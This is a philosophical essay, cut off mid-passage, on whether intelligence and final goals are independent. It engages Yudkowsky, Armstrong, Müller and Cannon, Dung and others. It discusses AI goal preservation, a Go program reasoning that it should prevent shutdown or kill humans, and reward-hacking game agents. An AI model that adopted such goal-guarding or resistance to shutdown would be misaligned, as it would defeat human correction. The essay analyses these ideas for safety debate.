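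A machine could revise its goal by Bayes' rule if it treated the goal as a guess about what is valuable. Suppose it has a credence of 0.7 that only paperclips are valuable and 0.3 that only happiness is. It thinks people would call paperclips worthless with probability 0.3 if the first hypothesis were true, and 0.9 if the second were. When people do call paperclips worthless, it multiplies 0.7 by 0.3 to get 0.21, and 0.3 by 0.9 to get 0.27. It then divides 0.27 by the sum of the two, 0.48, so its credence that only happiness is valuable rises from 0.3 to about 0.56. But this works only because the machine already treats people's opinions as evidence about value. It also has a further goal, to promote whatever is valuable, which the evidence has not changed.

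Lewis argued against identifying desires with beliefs about what is good. Suppose a woman has a credence of 1/2 that the council will build a park and 1/2 that a park would be good, and thinks neither makes the other more or less likely. On the view Lewis attacked, the strength of her desire for the park should equal her credence that it would be good, which is 1/2. Now she learns that at least one of the two claims is true. This rules out one of the four equally likely combinations, so her credence that a park would be good rises to 2/3. But her credence that it would be good *if the council builds it* is still 1/2. If a good park has a value of 1 and a bad one 0, Jeffrey's formula makes 1/2 the strength of her desire, which no longer matches her credence that a park would be good.

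On one repair, her desire should match her credence that the park would be good if the council builds it, and that credence hasn't changed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, several philosophers have proposed versions of the view that escape Lewis's argument, and others think his proof relies on a false assumption. So it seems possible to treat goals as guesses about value without breaking the rules of decision theory, but those rules don't require it.

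Von Neumann and Morgenstern asked which patterns of preference fit a utility function. Their proof works for any utility function, so it can't be used to distinguish good goals from bad ones. A Humean may take the lack of a rule for correcting final goals as a sign that they are free of rational constraints, since people who have studied rational choice for decades would probably have found such a rule if it existed. This argument is weaker because they weren't looking for one.

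To conclude that goals are free, the Humean must also claim that practical rationality requires only consistency. Filipović observes that normative decision theorists usually make this claim, but it is not part of the theorem. Parfit could accept all four axioms and still say that Indy ought to care about Tuesday's pain, just as a critic of the cheese prior can accept the rules of probability.

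## Whether an arbitrary goal weakens an agent as a false belief does

Decision theorists take an agent's prior and its final goals as given, so they find no fault with either as long as each is consistent. In practice, though, an agent with false beliefs tends to fail at what it attempts, while an odd goal seems only to change what it attempts. If strange goals also made agents less capable, that would count against the orthogonality thesis, and critics of the paperclip maximiser could point to a defect that even a Humean would recognise.

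### A wrong map and an unusual destination

Suppose a traveller wants to see Durham Cathedral, but his map puts Durham south of London, so he takes a train to Brighton. Another traveller, with an accurate map, wants to spend the day in a car park outside Swindon, for no further reason, and does so. The first traveller has failed by his own standards and would have been glad if someone had corrected his map. The second got what he wanted, and although his friends may think he wasted the day, telling him that the car park was dull would not have helped him.

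False beliefs do not always lead to failure. If the man with the bad map also confuses north and south when he reads the departure board, his two mistakes may cancel out and he may still get to Durham. But he can't count on this, and he would usually do better with a good map.

This comparison measures each man by his own goal. Someone who cares only about cathedrals will think the day in the car park went as badly as the day in Brighton. The difference therefore depends partly on the standard we choose, as it does in Bostrom's definition of intelligence. But it remains for tasks that both men need to do. The man going to the car park can read timetables and change trains as well as anyone. Similarly, a machine will need to do research, obtain materials and predict what people will do, whatever it wants. False beliefs about steel or people would make it worse at these tasks, but it isn't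 obvious why wanting paperclips would.

Yudkowsky argues that a sufficiently intelligent machine that wanted only paperclips would still study subjects like electromagnetism, because it would know that this would lead to more paperclips. He is replying to the suggestion that such a machine would lack curiosity, so it would neglect these subjects and fall behind. He says that anyone who suggests this must think that studying electromagnetism would lead to more paperclips.

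### Paperclips for pay

Yudkowsky's main argument for the thesis includes a scenario in which aliens offer a fortune for every paperclip. People who accepted the offer would have to work out how many paperclips each plan would produce and search for a plan that produced a lot. Neither task is especially hard, and they would still grow food. He concludes that an agent could do the same work without pay because it wanted the paperclips.

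Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the thesis. The weak form says that for any goal an agent could work out how to pursue, some possible agent pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient, because the only difficulty it faces is working out how to get what it wants. The strong form would be false if a paperclip maximiser needed a blind spot to stop it noticing that paperclips are pointless, and that blind spot made it a worse planner than someone who made paperclips for money.

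People could not achieve some goals however much they were paid. For example, they could not make the number of apples on a table both odd and even. The thesis therefore does not imply that an agent could be good at achieving such goals.

The argument is convincing about planning, since paid and unpaid paperclip makers have to answer the same questions. It is less convincing about self-reflection. A paid worker who asks why she is making paperclips has a good answer, but the machine's only answer is that it wants them. The argument from pay does not rule out that agents find it especially hard to keep any goal except kindness when they reflect on it, and Yudkowsky accepts that the strong form would be wrong if they did.

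He also considers whether the arguments for the thesis prove too much, since they might equally show that brilliant minds could believe 2 + 2 = 5. He admits that one argument does. The enormous range of possible minds is a reason to expect that some want paperclips, but it is just as good a reason to expect that some are bad at arithmetic. The argument from pay doesn't carry over so easily. An accountant could take money to write in a ledger that 2 + 2 = 5, but she would need to remember the right answer when she ordered supplies. If she really believed the wrong one, she would keep ordering the wrong amounts.

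### AIXI and its limits

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent, is the clearest example of an agent that can take almost any goal. It considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and, like Solomonoff's prior, gives shorter programs more weight. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. A designer could make the reward depend on paperclips or happiness, provided they could measure it, without changing the rest of the formula.

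Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer could carry out its calculations. A variant called AIXItl considers only programs of at most *l* bits that run for at most *t* steps, but the time it needs for each decision still grows in proportion to *t* × 2^*l*. If *l* is only 300, 2^*l* is about 2 × 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

AIXItl's goals also concern only its sensory input. If its reward depends on how many paperclips its camera shows, it may do better by putting a photograph of them in front of the lens than by building a factory. Yudkowsky says it would be hard to adapt this design to pursue goals about objects in the world. He doesn't regard this as a counterexample, because the thesis is that some possible design could pursue a given goal, not that every design could.

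AIXI's designer has much less freedom over its beliefs. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that a badly chosen prior can make AIXI perform terribly. For example, AIXI might start out nearly certain that it will never receive another reward if it departs from some fixed routine. As long as the routine yields reasonably high rewards, it will never experiment, so it will never find out that it was wrong. This supports the contrast between the two travellers, although the agent still does the best it can by its own prior.

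### Armstrong's three steps

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, tries to get from ideal agents to ones that people could build. He first argues that superintelligent agents with almost any goal could exist in our universe. He imagines giving an impossibly powerful agent like AIXI a goal and asking it to design a machine that could run in the real world and would achieve that goal as well as possible. Someone who thinks no efficient agent could have the goal must hold that this designer would fail, that a human society with a million years and every incentive would also fail, and that no process of evolution or training could ever produce such an agent.

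This shows how much an opponent has to deny, but not quite that the opponent is wrong. If wanting paperclips hampered any agent in our universe, the designer would find this out and deliver the best of the mediocre agents available. Armstrong's most persuasive point is that a human society that badly wanted to achieve the goal could surely make progress towards it, and that society would itself be a capable agent with that goal. This is close to Yudkowsky's argument from pay.

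In his second step, Armstrong argues that if people can build machines with human-level intelligence, they can give those machines a very wide range of goals. This is easy if the machine has a separate utility function that its builders can replace. Many systems, including neural networks and human beings, do not work like that, so Armstrong also points to the variety of human motives. People include saints, serial killers, firefighters and conceptual artists, and a digital copy of any of them would have that person's goals. His third step extends the conclusion to any superintelligence that people could build, directly or through other machines. He accepts that his arguments make this likely but do not prove it.

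The variety of human motives is good evidence that people of similar intelligence can want very different things. It is weaker evidence that an agent can have only one goal, because as far as anyone knows, nobody has ever wanted only one thing. Even the strangest people on Armstrong's list presumably also wanted food and sleep.

### Gandhi and the murder pill

Yudkowsky argues that even a brilliant paperclip maximiser would have a reason not to change its own goal. He imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse, because he would expect to commit murders after taking it, and he doesn't want people to be murdered. The paperclip maximiser would likewise refuse to become benevolent, because it would then make fewer paperclips.

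The argument depends on how an agent evaluates its future. Suppose a machine that wants paperclips can make 10 a day for two days. It could instead switch its goal to cakes after the first day and make 100 of them on the second. The table shows how many points the machine would give each plan if every paperclip or cake it wanted were worth one point.

| How the machine scores its plans | Keep wanting paperclips | Switch to cakes |
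|---|---|---|
| By its present goal, over both days | 20 | 10 |
| By whatever goal it has on each day | 20 | 110 |
| By its present goal, today only | 10 | 10 |

Gandhi evaluates his future by his present goal, so he protects that goal. A machine that scored each day by that day's goal would instead have reason to adopt the easiest goal available. A machine that never looked beyond today would have no reason to protect or change its future goals, but it also couldn't plan past today.

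Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, object that instrumental rationality requires agents to take the means to whatever goals they have, but not to keep those goals. They argue that in giving up a goal, an agent never fails to take the means to a goal it still has. In one of their examples, Ronya wants to eat cake whenever somebody offers it to her. On Monday night she abandons this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. Her refusal conflicts with her old goal, but not with any goal she has on Tuesday.

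A critic in the online discussion of the paper simplifies another of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button, but she doesn't press it. The critic thinks this decision is irrational because, when she makes it, she still wants a blue wall and is neglecting something she must do to get one. Southan and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They accept that it is normally irrational to deprive oneself of the means to one's end, but make an exception when the means is having the goal. The critic replies that neglecting the necessary means is instrumentally irrational even if the agent no longer has the goal when the failure comes.

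The critic seems right about Marian. She wants the wall to be blue, and losing interest in its colour won't make it blue. Ronya's case is more convincing because, as Parfit observed, some desires are conditional on their own persistence. Someone who looks forward to an evening swim usually wants to swim only if he still feels like it then, and most people want cake in the same way. But Gandhi wants people to stay alive even if he stops caring about them. The paperclip maximiser, as people usually describe it, is like Gandhi in this respect.

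Even if the timing problem is a good objection, it doesn't make strange goals unstable. In the same discussion, a coauthor of the paper accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that future AI systems may well want to protect their goals. The paper claims only that abandoning a goal isn't instrumentally irrational. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow used decision theory to examine agents whose basic desires are chosen at random, and found that instrumental rationality gives them some tendency to preserve those desires.

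Agents seem to protect their beliefs less than their goals, but they protect their priors much as they protect their goals. Yudkowsky considers someone who thinks the sky is green, and therefore wouldn't want to make himself believe it is blue. If he thinks there is some chance that it is blue, he has a good reason to look up and believe whatever he sees. The counterinductive person, however, would refuse a pill that made him trust induction, because he would expect it to make his predictions worse. So the fact that an agent would keep a goal after examining itself is not evidence that the goal is reasonable.

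### Bad beliefs that cost nothing

If bad beliefs were irrational only because they lead people to fail, Humeans could say that the paperclip maximiser's goal is not irrational, since it doesn't make the machine fail at anything it wants to do. Thomas Kelly (2003) argues against this account of belief in *Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality*. He may have no goal that would be served by knowing whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed, but if he came across strong evidence that Russell was, he would have a strong reason to believe it. Similarly, people who plan to see a film often prefer not to know how it ends, but if a friend blurts out the ending, they have good reason to believe it.

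One reply is that everyone has a general goal of believing what is true. Kelly thinks this is false, since there are many subjects on which people don't care whether they have true beliefs. Another reply is that people can't predict which beliefs will turn out to matter, so they do better to respect the evidence on every subject. This explains why careless believing is a bad habit, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with a single lapse that will never affect anything, such as when a man with no interest in the moon believes it is made of cheese. Even if a millionaire paid him to hold this belief, it would still go against his evidence.

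If Kelly is right, the contrast between the two travellers does not show that final goals are free of rational constraints. A belief can be irrational without harming the agent who holds it, so a goal might be as well. A critic still has to say what supports a goal as evidence supports a belief. If the critic can do that, the paperclip maximiser's success at everything it does won't show that its goal is rational.

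### Goals that do cost ability

Some goals weaken the agents that have them. Bostrom mentions a mind that wants to be stupid. Armstrong adds an agent that wants to impress people who want it to be less efficient, and one whose goal is so complicated that the agent needs twenty years to check what it is. He excludes such goals from his version of the thesis. A goal can also weaken an agent through its beliefs. A machine whose final goal was to be certain that the moon is made of cheese would have a reason to avoid photographs of lunar rock and to damage its own ability to interpret them.

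Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, suspects that the list of goals that weaken an agent could be longer than defenders of the thesis expect. In a comment on Yudkowsky's article, he objects to Yudkowsky's 99 per cent confidence in the thesis. Keeping a powerful system devoted to one goal might take constant effort, because processes inside it that were better at spreading themselves would otherwise take over. Some of the best methods might also work only for goals about a machine's own sense data, so a machine with any other goal would have to spend some of its resources adapting them. Christiano thinks these difficulties are more likely to hinder the pursuit of "human values" than the pursuit of paperclips.

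Christiano illustrates how much a small loss of productivity would matter by imagining two projects competing to dominate the world. Their productivity varies randomly, with a standard deviation of a factor of two. If one project's goal makes it 5 per cent less productive, its chance of being ahead falls only from 50 to about 48 per cent. The disadvantage would grow over a longer contest if the random variation averaged out. So the strong form could be slightly false with little practical effect, although Christiano warns that people can easily underestimate how inefficient an approach is.

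Other goals depend on a false theory. Chemists once thought that burning materials gave off a substance called phlogiston. A commenter on Yudkowsky's article asks whether a powerful agent could have the final goal of maximising it. Once the agent learned that phlogiston doesn't exist, it would have to give up or decide what to count as phlogiston. Hume would say that its desire rested on a false belief. Someone who wanted phlogiston only to heat his house could switch to whatever actually produces heat, but an agent that wants it for its own sake has no further goal by which to choose a substitute.

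A goal about paperclips is much safer, because paperclips will not turn out to be imaginary, but the commenter wonders whether a machine would count a device as a paperclip if it held sheets together by static electricity. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed translating an agent's goals when its theory changes by matching states in the old theory with the states in the new one that behave most similarly. This seems sensible, but an agent that used a different method would not be making a factual mistake. Agents with goals of this kind therefore can't keep their goals entirely separate from their beliefs, though they can still be very intelligent.

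### Recent critics of the strong form

Jessica Taylor, in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, argues that goals are neither independent of intelligence nor fixed by it. She denies that all agents' final goals converge as they become more intelligent, because Bayesian theory and von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms leave too much open. But she also denies that a mind divides neatly into beliefs that improve with thought and values that stay the same. Some of an agent's values depend on its concepts, which change as it learns, and translating the old values into the new concepts alters them. Carol and Dan pose another problem for this division, because they made the same choices with different credences and values.

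Taylor's argument affects the strong form, which says that an agent with an arbitrary goal faces no difficulty beyond that of pursuing it. It doesn't affect the weak form, because an agent whose values shift somewhat as it learns could still end up wanting something very odd.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, goes further than Taylor. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible and that intelligence does not bring kindness, but it disputes that such goals would survive realistic training, self-modification and competition. It argues that a paperclip maximiser would have to keep translating "paperclip", a human-scale concept, into whatever physics it discovered. Rivals that valued intelligence and power for their own sake would not have this extra work, so they would tend to win. The essay draws on Nick Land's view that selection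 turns means, such as acquiring resources or becoming more intelligent, into ends.

The extra work of translating a goal into new concepts is a real objection to the strong form, but it may be small, and rivals would have to do something similar. A machine that wants more intelligence also has to decide what counts as intelligence as its concepts change. The claim about competition is mostly separate from both forms, since it concerns which agents would last, not which are possible or how well they could plan. A goal could also disappear under selection without being irrational.

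One reader replies that ants are enormously successful without being clever, and that huge numbers of simple, fast-changing agents might beat a few brilliant ones. The author answers that ants are not competing with people for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. The essay itself discusses a probably better objection, that a machine with a crude goal might need to win only once, if it destroyed its rivals before competition could change it. The author replies that the machine would still need to watch for new threats and repair itself, which would take great intelligence. That seems true, but a paperclip maximiser could do all this for the sake of its paperclips.

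Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that intelligence can't work without a rich set of values. A chess player with about 30 possible moves on each of about 60 turns faces roughly 4 × 10^88 sequences, far too many to check. The real world offers vastly more possibilities, so an agent needs some way to select which ones to consider. In animals, Heylighen says, pain, taste and fear evolved to do this, together with the ability to predict. Large language models absorb similar guidance from human writing. He thinks that if an engineer asked a language model to design an efficient paperclip factory, it would never suggest using human flesh. He concludes that an agent devoted to a single goal would either be overwhelmed by possibilities or remain confined to a very narrow task.

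This is the most serious of the three challenges because it also affects the weak form, at least for agents that could exist in the real world. Heylighen is surely right that no agent can examine every possibility, but the guidance an agent needs doesn't have to include kindness, or anything it wants for its own sake. In losing chess, players try to get rid of their own pieces, and good players learn to notice moves that would be disastrous in ordinary chess. People the aliens paid to make paperclips would likewise learn which facts about steel were worth their attention. A machine could learn the same habits to serve a different goal.

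Heylighen's description of language models may explain why some existing systems would not behave like paperclip maximisers, but it doesn't show that other systems couldn't. He himself warns that AI agents selected for their ability to survive and copy themselves could evolve values that conflict with human ones while remaining intelligent and adaptable.

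## Whether greater intelligence would correct a strange goal

Some critics of the orthogonality thesis accept that an intelligent machine might begin with a strange goal, but expect it to give the goal up as it becomes more intelligent. They think wanting only paperclips, for example, is irrational and that a good enough reasoner would notice. Even if they are right that it is irrational, they still have to explain why greater intelligence would lead the machine to give up the goal.

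### From truth to motive

*If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* sets out the optimistic argument. More intelligent agents tend to have more true beliefs. If there are moral truths, these agents will tend to have more true moral beliefs as well. Believing that something is wrong tends to stop people doing it, so a superintelligent agent will probably have morally acceptable goals. The argument depends on three claims:

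1. There is a truth about which final goals are worth having.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would find it.
3. Finding it would change what the agent pursues.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He is sceptical about it but doesn't rule it out. Street would reject the first claim, because she thinks reasons depend on a person's own attitudes. Chappell accepts the first claim but doubts the second. Hume's followers deny that a belief could change what an agent wants without some existing desire.

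The third claim has no counterpart for beliefs. A man who comes to see that the moon is made of rock thereby stops believing that it is made of cheese, but a machine that comes to see that paperclips are worthless might still want them.

One reader of the essay objects that each step describes only a tendency, and that several tendencies in a row may not make the conclusion likely. Suppose the first step has a probability of 0.8, the second 0.7 if the first is true, and the third 0.6 if the first two are true. Each step is more likely than not, but the probability that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.34.

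Even if all three claims are true, the machine's new goal might look as strange to people as the old one. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of a machine that discovers that pleasure is the only thing worth having. It would then have a reason to turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which is unlikely to be human brains. Bostrom suggests keeping the Milky Way for people and letting the machine have the rest of the accessible universe.

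### Learning calculus and learning ethics

In *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, Bentham's Bulldog defends the second claim by comparing ethics with mathematics. A machine that could take over the world would have to know calculus, and would surely know that there can't be a married bachelor. Nobody discovers these truths by detecting numbers or possibilities with an instrument. If the machine can find truths of this kind, he argues, it could find moral ones too. He sees no more reason to expect it to reason badly only about what is worth pursuing than to expect it to reason badly only about black holes. He still gives the orthogonality thesis a probability of about 50 per cent.

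Comparing a strange goal to a mistaken belief leaves out how mistakes are discovered. If a machine makes errors in calculus, the bridges it designs will fall down, and if it believes in a married bachelor, it has contradicted itself. A machine that values only paperclips need not run into either problem. Mathematicians also make discoveries in mathematics that has no practical use, but they do so by proving things from axioms they already accept, whereas the machine and its critics disagree about the axioms.

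Replying to Bentham's Bulldog, Chappell compares the possible sets of beliefs to a spider's web with many centres, each a fully coherent outlook. Wherever an agent starts on the web, reasoning usually leads it towards greater coherence. Nothing marks the true outlook as true, so an agent that starts close to a false one will probably end up there. A paperclip maximiser that reflected for a million years might only become more consistent in its pursuit of paperclips.

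Bentham's Bulldog answers that reasoning does more than make people's existing views coherent. Someone who at first sees nothing wrong with future-Tuesday indifference can come to see on reflection that it is irrational. But this person may only have learned to treat like cases alike, which makes their views more coherent. A better example would be someone who cared only about paperclips and came to see by reflection alone that pain is bad. Nobody has met such a person, and it is hard to say what the reflection would consist of.

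Nobody expects a superintelligent machine to have a counterinductive outlook, even though such an outlook is also coherent, so Chappell's argument may appear to prove too much. A good explanation is that engineers discard machines that predict badly, and a counterinductive machine would predict very badly. They might not discard a machine for having a strange goal, especially if it did useful work in the meantime. So even someone who thinks the standards for beliefs and goals are equally objective should be more confident that future machines will share our inductive habits than that they will share our values.

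Bentham's Bulldog also suggests that a machine could learn the value of pleasure by feeling some. If it wasn't conscious, it might try to become so, just as people might try an experience that many alien species told them was the best thing in the universe. But people would try it because they already want good experiences, whereas the paperclip maximiser would judge the experiment by its effect on the number of paperclips.

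Chappell's account of disagreement suggests that if a superintelligent machine had read all of moral philosophy and still favoured paperclips, people needn't suspect that it knew something they didn't. When two thermometers give different readings, at least one is faulty, and each owner has some reason to distrust their own. Chappell contrasts this with two people who reason flawlessly, and know it, but start from different assumptions about value. Their disagreement doesn't reveal a mistake to either of them, because neither has made one by their own standards. The machine's opinion would be good evidence about value only if it had started from good assumptions, so its switching from paperclips to happiness would not by itself confirm that happiness is worth pursuing.

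### Soldiers, generals and Go

Müller and Cannon's *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) offers a different reason to doubt that a superintelligent machine would keep a strange goal. The paper criticises the standard argument that AI threatens human survival. The argument's first premise is that superintelligent machines are a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and its second is the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon think each premise is true in some sense of "intelligence", but not in the same sense. To escape human control, a machine would need more of the *general* intelligence that people have. The orthogonality thesis is about *instrumental* intelligence, the skill of achieving whatever goals one has been given.

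A machine with general intelligence could presumably reflect on its goals, since people can, and might then change them. A machine with only instrumental intelligence might be like existing programs that play Go better than any human. These programs don't threaten anyone, because they have no information about the world beyond the board.

Müller and Cannon compare the two kinds of intelligence to a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while the general has to keep reconsidering what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. They then imagine a vastly improved Go program. People who worry about AI expect it to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and perhaps that killing all humans would improve its chances. These thoughts go beyond the game, as the general's go beyond a single battle. Yet the same people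 do not expect the program to realise that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to expect the first kind of realisation but not the second.

Their own example of a general who withdraws from a battle suggests there might be a difference between considering more means and questioning the goal. The general is still trying to win the war. She has considered a wider range of means, but she hasn't asked whether her side deserves to win. Many human generals do ask that, which shows that one mind can do both, but not that a mind that considers more means must also question its goal.

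Häggström argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, since a machine that is extremely good at achieving its goals in many environments is what someone would need to turn the world into paperclips. He also distinguishes two ways a thought might be "accessible" to the Go program. The program can certainly *consider* whether killing all humans has negative utility, but whether it will *conclude* this depends partly on whether the claim is true. He adds "the moon is made of green cheese" to the list of thoughts. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude this, because it is false. If "negative utility" means winning fewer games of Go, killing everyone has no negative utility in itself, so a very intelligent program would also reject the claim that it does.

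This works only if the program interprets value in terms of its own goal. Häggström admits that a realist will object, so he tries other meanings of value. The program could work out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments more often, or would reduce the balance of pleasure over suffering. In either case it could agree that this is true and ask why it should care. This reply fails if the Moral Realism Tall Order is true, because the program will then find out what is objectively right and act on it. Otherwise the program will keep playing to win.

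The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a brilliant paperclip maximiser couldn't overcome its narrow view and see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have been a paperclip maximiser. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later conceded that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a fixed final goal of that kind. The answer also doesn't settle which of the two goals a real machine would have. People who set out to build a paperclip maximiser might not know which kind they had built, since both would behave the same way until one of them found something worthier.

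Häggström thinks a paperclip maximiser could change its goal under the right incentives. A stronger machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip it found unless the maximiser adopted ecosystem preservation as its goal, and promise to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it did. The maximiser would agree because it would expect more paperclips to exist as a result. The same reasoning would usually lead it to refuse to change its goal.

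Müller and Cannon are right that Bostrom's definition of intelligence doesn't settle what a machine with humanlike powers of reflection would do. But they offer little evidence that such a machine would improve its goals, beyond noting that humans sometimes improve theirs. They briefly consider a machine that sees what is right but has no motivation to do it, and say that anyone who relies on this possibility needs a separate argument for it.

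### Whether the machine would care

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung argues that Müller and Cannon have misunderstood the orthogonality thesis, which allows for a link between intelligence and moral reasoning. A superintelligent machine might write better ethics papers than any philosopher and have no wish to act on them. If it wanted only paperclips, it could learn from a sound argument that it ought to give them up and still have no motive to do so.

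People seem to change their final goals after reflection, so Dung has to explain why machines would be different. He suggests that people's real final goals may be basic biological drives, such as the desires for food and oxygen, which nobody reasons himself out of. This leaves out much that people appear to want for its own sake, such as a friend's success. He also suggests that the process that gives a machine its goals may be separate from its reasoning, unlike in humans. That is more plausible, but it depends on how people build the machine.

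The most direct challenge to Dung comes from *moral internalism*, the view that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation, or some reason, to do it. If internalism about motivation is true, and a superintelligent machine would know what is right, it would have some motivation to do it. Dung points out that the premises of this argument are fairly popular. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 65.35 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41.18 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral internalism. Slightly more, 44.80 per cent, favoured externalism, which denies that moral judgements necessarily motivate.

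These figures don't show how many people accept both premises. If the same people answered both questions, the share could be anywhere from about 7 to 41 per cent. Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which would make the share lower than if the two views were unrelated. Still, a substantial minority of specialists may accept both premises, so the position deserves an answer.

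Dung's answer starts with the amoralist, who knows a great deal about ethics and gives good moral advice, but isn't motivated by any of it. Psychopaths may be real examples. Internalists usually accept that someone could behave like this, but deny that she is sincerely making moral judgements. Perhaps she is only reporting what other people call right, or lacks some concept that they have. Internalism is therefore a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, and does not predict what will happen inside a machine as it learns more ethics. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips, an internalist can conclude that it didn't mean what it said, but, as Dung remarks, this is not comforting.

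A critic could reply that the machine doesn't really know that killing is wrong, so there is a truth it has failed to find. In that sense of "know", the second claim is false and the third may be true. But the machine could still pass any ethics exam and predict exactly what would shock people, so its ignorance would never spoil its plans, and it would have no reason of its own to want to correct it.

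Many internalists hold weaker views. Some say that moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a paperclip maximiser might be neither. Others say that the motivation is real but that other desires can defeat it. A man may sincerely think he ought to visit his aunt but then spend the afternoon watching television. A machine could likewise be slightly reluctant to kill people but do it anyway because it wanted the paperclips more.

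In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson gives a different reason for expecting moral knowledge to have some effect on motives. He accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist, since some people with IQs of 180 have mastered philosophy and literature but now care mostly about heroin. But he thinks such cases are unusual, and that separating intelligence so completely from good goals normally takes some effort. He therefore replaces the orthogonality thesis with what he jokingly calls the Pretty Large Angle Thesis, and thinks anyone who believes that education makes people morally better should do the same. He argues that education has helped people achieve their goals and has also improved those goals, for example by widening people's sympathies and contributing to the abolition of slavery.

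A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's essay replies that knowledge has this effect because most people already have some moral goals. Learning that stealing hurts people will make a child want to stop, but not a psychopath. A stupid paperclip maximiser that took lessons from a clever one would learn better ways to make paperclips. This explains Aaronson's examples at least as well as his own account does. People who came to oppose slavery after reading about the lives of slaves presumably already cared about suffering.

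Aaronson also describes the Second World War as an enormous test of the orthogonality thesis. The more moral side won partly because it attracted better scientists. But many of those scientists had fled because the Nazis persecuted Jews, and the winning side included Stalin's Soviet Union. The war is therefore some evidence about where intelligent people wanted to live, but much weaker evidence about how intelligence affects a person's goals.

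His remarks about existing AI systems are more useful. He asks what ChatGPT's goal is, and observes that one could say it is to be friendly and helpful, to predict the next piece of text accurately, both, or neither. Future machines might also have partial or changeable goals. The arguments against correction are strongest when a machine has a single fixed goal. A machine that wanted paperclips but also cared a little about being wise could use the second goal to criticise the first, as people do with their own conflicting desires.

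### Whether learning about people brings concern for them

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggests that a machine with general intelligence would probably have some goals of this kind. He argues that the abilities to respond to evidence and to ethical considerations may develop from the same root. Babies have to predict the people around them, because those people are the most important part of their environment. By nine months, infants can infer other people's goals from their actions. They gradually learn to represent how things are for others as well as for themselves. By three or four, children question adults' rules that they think are harmful or unfair. If ethics grows out of general learning in this way, people couldn't easily remove it from an intelligent machine without damaging its other abilities.

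Railton cites research on psychopaths as suggestive evidence. They tend to have trouble paying attention, controlling their impulses and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves, despite their reputation for cold rationality. He allows that some manipulative people are clever and successful, but thinks they depend on everyone else's trust and cooperation. A community of such people would learn less than one whose members shared what they knew. Self-driving cars, for instance, would take much less time to learn to drive safely if they pooled their data than if each used its own to gain an advantage.

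A machine has to represent what people want in order to predict them, but it can do so without wanting it for them. A confidence trickster, for example, has to understand his victims extremely well. The evidence about psychopaths is hard to interpret because a single disorder could damage both their planning and their concern for others, even if neither depends on the other. Railton's point about communities is harder to answer, but a paperclip maximiser could make copies of itself. Because the copies would all want the same thing, they could share everything they learned without caring about anyone else.

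Dung says that an opponent of the orthogonality thesis has to show that agents need certain final goals to have or learn certain abilities, and that Railton doesn't attempt this. That is slightly unfair, because Railton suggests that curiosity and a readiness to trust others may be the starting points from which people learn so much. If a learner had to value knowledge or cooperation for its own sake, some final goals would be necessary. But a machine could value both and still want to cover the earth in paperclips. Railton claims only that ethical sensitivity may not be optional, not that every superintelligent machine would be moral.

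### Evidence from trained models

Dung thinks existing AI systems provide some evidence that greater intelligence wouldn't correct a strange goal. In reinforcement learning, designers choose a reward function, which scores what the system does, and training makes the system better at earning a high score. This works with almost any reward function, as long as the rewards are not too rare. Some systems that play video games have learned to go round in circles for ever because this scores more than playing properly. They become extremely skilful at something pointless, and their skill doesn't lead them to stop. However, these systems work in very narrow environments and can't think about ethics. Dung accepts that nobody knows whether every reward function could produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence.

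Large language models are a better test because they have learned a great deal about ethics. As they become more capable, their factual beliefs tend to converge because they answer more of the same questions correctly. If intelligence also helps agents discover what is worth wanting, one might expect the values of different models to converge.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied the preferences of 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which it preferred, telling it to answer only "A" or "B". They chose the most informative of the 124,750 possible pairs. They also repeated questions with the options in the opposite order, so a model that always answered "A" would count as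 indifferent.

The researchers fitted a utility function to each model's answers. They assumed that a model's utility for an outcome varies randomly around an average in a bell curve. If two outcomes have averages that differ by 1, and each utility has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the outcome with the higher average about 84 per cent of the time. When such predictions closely fit a model's answers, the model is choosing as if it had a stable ranking of the outcomes.

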